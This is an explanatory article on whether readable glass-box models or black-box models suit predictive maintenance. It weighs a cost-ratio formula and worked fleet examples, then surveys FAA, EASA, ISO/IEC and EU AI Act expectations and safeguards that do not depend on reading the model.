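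They then suppose that an explanation makes repairs cheaper, for example by pointing the mechanic to the right part. They write α for the share of the maintenance cost that remains, so the condition becomes α × m/f < precision. If the linear model's explanations cut maintenance costs by 35.3%, α is 0.647, and the model breaks even at about the same m/f as the network. The two may still save different amounts, because savings also depend on how many faults each one finds. No one measured whether the linear model's explanations make engine repairs 35% cheaper.

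### How much explanations would have to save

To compare two models, Hughes and colleagues divide the money a model saves by the money that a perfect but unexplained predictor would save. For a model with explanations, the ratio is

[recall − α(m/f)(recall + FP/failures)] / (1 − m/f)

Recall is the share of failures that the model detects. The sum in the second pair of brackets is the number of warnings, correct or false, per actual failure. A black box without explanations has α = 1. A score of 1 matches the perfect predictor, and a negative score means the model costs more than it saves. A readable model can score above 1 because the perfect predictor is still assumed to have full maintenance costs.

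To illustrate the ratio, they simulated 300 remaining lives and two sets of forecasts with random errors, using larger errors for the set that represented the readable model. They converted both sets into yes-or-no warnings of failure within 14 days, a period that might suit an operator who plans repairs weekly. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, explanations had to cut the cost of maintenance by 37% for the readable model to match the black box. When m/f was below 0.22, the readable model could not match the black box even if explanations made maintenance free.

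The figure of 0.22 is specific to this simulation. Setting α to zero for the readable model and comparing the two ratios gives a general limit. The readable model can catch up only if

m/f ≥ (black box's recall − readable model's recall) / (black box's warnings per failure)

If the simulated black box gave about one warning per failure, a limit of 0.22 means it detected about 22 percentage points more failures than the readable model. The simulation did not include a readable model, so this gap is an assumption. The tests of EBMs on engines, tools and welds found much smaller gaps, but those gaps were in average error rather than recall.

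False alarms can also determine which model scores better, as with the two models for truck air-pressure failures. In an imagined fleet of 1,000 trucks with ten about to fail, the transformer detects 83% of failures and raises 141 false alarms, while the EBM detects 80% and raises 54. If maintenance costs 2% as much as a failure, similar to the ratio between Scania's costs for a false alarm and a missed failure, the transformer scores 0.54 and the EBM 0.69, without counting the value of explanations. If staff inspect first and an inspection costs a tenth as much as maintenance, the transformer scores 0.80 and the EBM 0.79. Inspections make false alarms less costly, so the transformer's slightly higher recall puts it ahead, although that difference in recall comes from a single truck out of 30.

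Hughes and colleagues warn that such scores are misleading if the failure rate in the test data differs from the rate in service. Failures were far more common among the original 107 trucks, so the transformer's false alarms would have cost almost nothing there by comparison.

### When a failure costs 100 times as much as the repair

Suppose a failure costs $100,000 and the maintenance that prevents it costs $1,000, so m/f is 0.01. A fleet has 100 failures a year. The black box detects 95 of them and raises 50 false alarms. The readable model detects 93, and we assume in its favor that its explanations make all maintenance free.

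| | Black box | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures prevented | 95 | 93 |
| Cost of those failures | $9,500,000 | $9,300,000 |
| Maintenance after warnings | $145,000 | $0 |
| Money saved | $9,355,000 | $9,300,000 |
| Share of the perfect predictor's saving | 0.945 | 0.939 |

The black box still saves more money. Explanations could save at most its entire maintenance cost of $145,000, while missing two more failures costs $200,000. Eliminating the maintenance cost would offset a recall difference of at most 1.45 percentage points, and halving it would offset about 0.7 points.

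An operator can rarely measure recall that precisely. In a test with 30 failures, one extra miss changes recall by more than twice the difference that would decide the choice here. Distinguishing a recall of 95% from one of 93.55% would take about 4,000 failures per model if the models were tested on different failures, or fewer if they were tested on the same ones. So the operator often cannot tell which model detects more failures and is therefore the better choice under the formula.

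The example also shows why high stakes alone are not an argument for a glass box. When each failure costs more, m/f is smaller, so savings on repairs matter less and recall matters more. If the readable model detects as many failures as the black box, it is the better choice whatever a failure costs, provided that it raises no more false alarms and its explanations save some money.

### What the calculation leaves out

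The formula uses recall measured on test data, and a readable model can reveal that those data are misleading. For example, the dangerous version of the pneumonia model would have scored better under the formula. If an operator cancelled the weekly inspections that had kept old compressors working, recall in service could be far below recall in the test. The formula leaves out the value of discovering such a problem, which could exceed all the savings on repairs.

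Some harm also has no agreed price. An operator can add compensation for injuries to f, but the result depends on how the operator values a life, and the people on the road had no say in that. A total in dollars doesn't show who bears the risk. A model might save money overall but miss most failures on one type of truck, whose drivers would gain nothing from the saving.

In the formula, the only effect of an explanation is to make repairs cheaper. But a wrong explanation can send the mechanic to the wrong part, and α would then be above 1. An explanation could also change the effective recall by leading staff to dismiss correct warnings or accept wrong predictions, as in the apartment experiments.

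A black-box model might also save on repairs, since its SHAP scores could help a mechanic find the fault. If so, its α should also be below 1. The fair comparison is between the two models' values of α, but nobody appears to have measured either in a working fleet. Hughes and colleagues recommend their ratio for screening candidate models early, and say that a large investment needs a fuller account of costs over the system's whole life.

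### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has some of the strictest safety rules of any industry, and its regulators have published plans for machine learning. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) is a non-binding plan that mainly covers systems that operate in flight. It mentions maintenance as an existing use of AI but sets no separate conditions for forecasts that a workshop uses on the ground.

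The FAA expects its current regulations for aircraft equipment to be adequate for models that stay fixed after training. These regulations are about performance, and require the designer to show that the equipment does its job and that any failure has acceptably small consequences. The amount of evidence required depends on how bad a failure would be, on a five-step scale from no safety effect to catastrophic. The FAA wants companies to start with uses at the lower end of the scale.

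Readability matters because engineers normally justify a design by tracing each detailed requirement to a more general one. For example, a requirement that a valve close within a second might follow from a limit on cabin pressure. Engineers can't trace the weights of a trained neural network this way, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. The FAA calls such weights "often inscrutable to human review" and adds that engineers may be unable even to identify the ways a network could misbehave.

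The FAA's roadmap proposes more testing as the remedy, with extensive stress tests of the model and further tests of the system and the whole aircraft. After approval, the operator would keep monitoring for problems. The FAA also expects an industry standard for validating algorithms as black boxes where that is adequate. The roadmap mentions explainability only as one of several research topics.

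A glass-box model would also have to meet these demands, because training sets the curves of an EBM too. But an engineer could check a finished curve against a requirement, for instance that the forecast of remaining life never rises with temperature. Checking an MLP for the same property would take a verifier or a very large number of test runs. A readable model could therefore make part of the evidence easier to produce. This advantage would recur, since the FAA wants new assurance for every retrained version.

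The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules specifically for AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) names predictive maintenance among the uses the industry is exploring. The agency asks for enough information for users and authorities to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, and says the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". A clear statement of which pumps a model covers could meet part of this demand without showing how the model works internally.

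EASA also addresses software tools used by approved organisations, which could include a maintenance company's forecasting program. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If staff rely on an output in a safety-related activity without this check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

For a maintenance forecast, this distinction probably depends on the inspection schedule. Staff can verify a warning by opening the machine, but when the model gives no warning, they check the machine only if normal inspections continue. A company that uses forecasts only to add inspections can therefore argue that it verifies the model's forecasts whether or not they contain a warning, while a company that cancels inspections because of a forecast is relying on the model.

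These European rules are not final. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA plans a second proposal to connect this general framework to the existing regulations for each part of aviation. EASA told Halldale that the framework would classify systems by how much authority they have, and would also adjust the requirements according to their effect on safety. On EASA's four-level scale, a forecast that helps a planner decide would probably be Level 1, assistance to a human. A system that booked repairs by itself under human supervision would be closer to Level 2.

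### Functional safety and the EU AI Act

Outside aviation, engineers rely on functional-safety standards, which cover equipment that has to work correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency stop. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses the use of AI in this field. As a technical report, it gives guidance but cannot impose requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them. The 2024 report distinguishes three kinds of AI: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It treats explainability as one property among several, and describes designs in which a conventional component keeps the AI's behaviour within safe limits.

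ISO/IEC (2025) also published TS 6254, a specification on the objectives and methods of explainability and interpretability. It is a general information technology document, not a functional-safety standard.

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component, which the Act as adopted in 2024 defines as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The definition does not mention predictive maintenance, so whether a forecasting system counts as a safety component depends on what its forecasts are used for.

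A program that brings some brake inspections forward is hard to describe as a safety component if the usual inspections and the low-pressure warning in the cab remain. If the program fails, the truck is as safe as it was without it. The same program looks much more like a safety component if the operator stops the regular inspections and relies on the forecast, because a missed failure could then put an unsafe truck on the road.

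A safety component also has to meet further conditions to count as high-risk. If it is part of a product, the product has to fall under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act and need assessment by an outside body. For infrastructure, the Act covers safety components used in managing road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Its introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, so a forecast for a waterworks pump could be closer to counting as high-risk than one for a pump in a paper mill.

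The Act's requirements apply to aircraft and motor vehicles mainly through the laws for those products, which is why EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act. A truck manufacturer would likewise have to watch for changes in vehicle approval rules.

The Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires human oversight and a suitable level of accuracy, but does not prescribe a type of model. A glass-box model is one way to help users interpret a forecast. A black box with good documentation and tested explanations might also comply, but the supplier would have to defend explanations that can depend heavily on the settings of the explanation method.

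None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An operator who buys a model now could still be using it on those dates, so they should check its classification against the amended text.

### Protection that does not depend on reading the model

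The simplest safeguard is to limit what the forecast can change. Suppose a fleet inspects its compressors every 180 days. If the model forecasts a failure in 60 days, the operator inspects before then. If it forecasts a failure in 400 days, the operator still inspects at 180 days. However wrong the model is, a compressor never waits longer than it did under the old schedule, but the operator saves no inspections. The safeguard also depends on mechanics inspecting just as carefully when they have seen a forecast that the part is sound.

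The FAA is studying a more general version called runtime assurance, in which a separate system monitors the model's output and either keeps it within a preset limit or switches to a backup. One of its research questions is why a backup that can guarantee safe behaviour should not be the main system. In maintenance, the reason is usually cost, because a fixed schedule replaces many parts that are still sound.

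A second safeguard is a device that detects the failure in another way. If the model misses 5% of developing brake failures and a pressure switch misses 1%, and their misses are independent, both miss the failure in 0.05% of cases. But the model and the switch may use the same sensor. If a fault in that sensor makes both miss the failure in 0.5% of cases, the combined rate rises to about 0.55%, eleven times as high. A pressure switch also reacts only once pressure is low, which may leave the driver enough time to stop but not enough to reach a workshop.

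Monitoring in service can show that a model has become worse, though often slowly. Suppose a fleet has ten failures a year and the model is supposed to detect 95% of them. A model that still met this target would miss two or more failures in about 9% of years, so two misses in one year would not prove that it had become worse. The operator could get an earlier sign by checking whether new readings still fall within the range of the training data. That check works equally well for a black box, but it does not detect a change in how readings relate to failures.

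These safeguards are weakest where predictive maintenance could save the most. An operator who wants longer intervals between inspections has to remove the 180-day limit. If no other device detects the failure in time, and the records contain only 30 failures, the operator has to rely on a small test and assume that the future will resemble the data. The case for a readable model is strongest then, because engineers can look for patterns like the one for old compressors before they cancel an inspection. If a black box is clearly better at detecting failures, the operator can still use it to add inspections, and keep the existing schedule until there is enough evidence to change it.
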